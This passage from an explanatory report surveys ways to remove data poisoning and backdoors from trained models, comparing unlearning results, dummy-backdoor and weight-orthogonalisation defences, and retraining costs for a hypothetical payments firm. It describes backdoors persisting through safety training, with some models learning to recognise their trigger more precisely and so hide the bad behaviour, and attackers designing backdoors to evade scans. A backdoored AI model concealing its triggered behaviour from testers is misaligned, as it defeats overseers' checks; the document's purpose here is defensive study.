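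None of the methods matched retraining across the different attacks. They did best against poison meant to lower the image classifier's accuracy in general. The following results are for 1,250 poisoned pictures, or 2.5% of the data:

| Model | Accuracy on new pictures |
|---|---|
| Poisoned model, before any repair | 69.6% |
| Model retrained without the poison | 89.2% |
| Continued training on the clean pictures | 86.7% |
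| Continued training of the last layers only | 63.8% |
| Last layers wiped and retrained | 43.3% |
| Training on the poison in reverse | 10.0% |

Continued training on clean images recovered most of the lost accuracy. Three of the repairs made the model worse, and the last one reduced its accuracy to the level of random chance among ten categories.

A repair that restored general accuracy could still leave a hidden attack in place. Continued training, for example, generally failed against poison aimed at particular pictures. Success also depended on the kind of model, as training in reverse helped against targeted poison in the image classifier but not in GPT-2. One method that adds random noise during training cut the language model's accuracy by 10%.

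The usual test of unlearning can also mislead. It checks whether an observer can tell from the model's answers that a certain example was in the training data, and most of the methods did well on it. Pawelczyk and colleagues then used a more sensitive test. They added a faint random pattern to some training examples and found traces of it in the model after every unlearning method.

The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures. Poison moves the weights further than ordinary examples do, so a short repair can't move them fully back. It also moves them in a direction that clean examples barely affect. Training on payments without the odd reference code does little to change how the model treats the code, however many such payments it learns from. Experiments on much simpler models supported both explanations.

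*MUBox* (2025) came to a similar conclusion after testing unlearning on an image classifier with 2,500 or 5,000 poisoned pictures. It also assumed that the developer had identified the poisoned pictures. Results varied greatly with the type of attack, and one method that kept the model accurate with 2,500 poisoned pictures failed to do so with 5,000.

Some repairs can work even when only some of the poisoned examples are known. A method called selective synaptic dampening finds the weights that matter much more to the known bad examples than to the rest of the data, and shrinks them. According to *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, it removed one simple kind of backdoor when the researchers knew only 10% of the manipulated examples. Those weights may also be useful, so shrinking them can harm the model. Schoepf and Foster refined the method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68%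 to 1.41%.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

The further training that developers already use to make language models safe may not remove backdoors. In a 2024 study known as "Sleeper Agents", Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and then applied standard safety training. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that backdoors could persist through all three kinds the researchers tried: training on examples of good answers, reinforcement learning from people's ratings of answers, and adversarial training.

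In adversarial training, developers search for inputs that produce bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. Some models instead learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the bad behaviour harder to find. A team that saw only the improved test results would have thought the model was safe.

Given this study, the payments firm shouldn't rely on ordinary fine-tuning to clean a suspect open model. The study doesn't show that every backdoor survives, or that attackers can easily plant one this durable.

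### Newer repairs for language models

*Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) targets the backdoor more directly, but assumes that the defender knows the trigger and how the attacker inserts it into a prompt. It uses weight orthogonalisation, which edits the weights so that they can no longer produce a chosen pattern of activity inside the model. The defender can look for that pattern by comparing the model's activity with and without the trigger. The edited model is meant to answer a prompt containing the trigger as the unedited model would answer the same prompt without it, and to treat all other prompts as before.

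This could suit the payments firm if its fraud model were a language model, because the analyst has already found the reference code. The firm would still have to worry about an unnoticed second trigger.

*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) addresses unknown triggers. The researchers planted several backdoors in language models, including ones that made a model switch language or change the tone of its answers, then trained the models to ignore one trigger at a time. Removing one backdoor could significantly weaken the others without harming the models' performance. The researchers suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors during early training and remove them later, in the hope of also removing an attacker's backdoors.

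*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tested much the same idea. In one experiment, a model contained three backdoors that the defence treated as unknown, plus a dummy one with the trigger "BadMagic". Removing the dummy substantially reduced the success of all three. In another, the attacker's trigger was two separate pieces of text, and removing the dummy cut the attack's success to nearly zero. In both experiments, the defenders added the dummy during training. The paper's main comparison, on Meta's Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, compares the method with five others, including ordinary fine-tuning and pruning, which deletes some of the weights.

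The methods differ in how much the defender has to know beforehand:

| Method | Must know the poisoned examples? | Must know the trigger? |
|---|---|---|
| The eight methods that Pawelczyk and colleagues tested | All of them | No |
| Selective synaptic dampening | Some of them | No |
| Weight orthogonalisation, as in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* | No | Yes |
| Removing one known backdoor to weaken others | No | Only for the known one |
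| Planting and removing a dummy backdoor | No | Only for the dummy |

Dummy backdoors are the most promising of these for a firm that suspects a backdoor but can't find it. However, the result is hard to check. The researchers could measure success because they had planted the "unknown" backdoors themselves and knew the triggers. The payments firm could confirm that its dummy was gone, but it couldn't directly tell whether the attacker's backdoor was gone too. An attacker who knew about the method might also design a backdoor to survive it, as attackers did with one of the weight-based scans described earlier.

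### What retraining costs and who can afford it

Developers rarely publish how much computation a training run took, but a common rule of thumb gives an estimate. Training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token of data, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it.

Suppose the payments firm's fraud model has 1 billion parameters. The firm handles 200,000 payments a day, so its records from January 2024 to May 2026 cover about 175 million payments. At 50 tokens each, that is about 9 billion tokens. The table compares the fraud model with a language model of 400 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, about the scale of the largest open models of 2024. The figures are for a chip that performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and rents for $3 an hour.

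| | Fraud model | Large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations | 5.4 × 10¹⁹ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Chip-hours | About 38 | 25 million |
| Computing cost | About $110 | About $75 million |
| Time | Under five hours on 8 chips | 52 days on 20,000 chips |

These figures cover one successful run and exclude staff, data, failed attempts and the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. The leading models of late 2026 probably cost several times as much as the one in the table.

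The payments firm could retrain the fraud model ten times, leaving out different suspect data each time, for little more than $1,000 in computing. Deciding which data to trust would cost far more. Its 20 reviewers can check 3,000 payments a day in total, so checking all 175 million would take them about 160 years. The firm therefore needs a change log or a tracing method to identify what to leave out.

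If the fault lies in the open base model, the firm can't afford to retrain that model and probably lacks the training data. Its best option is to choose a different base and repeat the fine-tuning. The same applies to a small organisation that publishes an open model built on somebody else's. If the organisation trained its model from scratch, it may have to withdraw the model until it can pay for another training run.

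A leading AI company can pay for retraining but would lose weeks or months. Saved checkpoints help if the company added the poisoned data late in training, because engineers can resume from just before that point. They help less if the company shuffled all its data at the start, which spreads the poisoned data through the whole run. Unlearning with 10% of the original computation, as Pawelczyk and colleagues allowed, would still cost about $7.5 million for the model in the table.

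Such a company might therefore repair the current model as a temporary measure, restrict what it can do, and leave the poisoned data out of the next model it trains. Its customers would have to decide whether to rely on the repaired model in the meantime. A shop might accept the risk for a chatbot that recommends products, but the payments firm might not for an agent that approves invoices.
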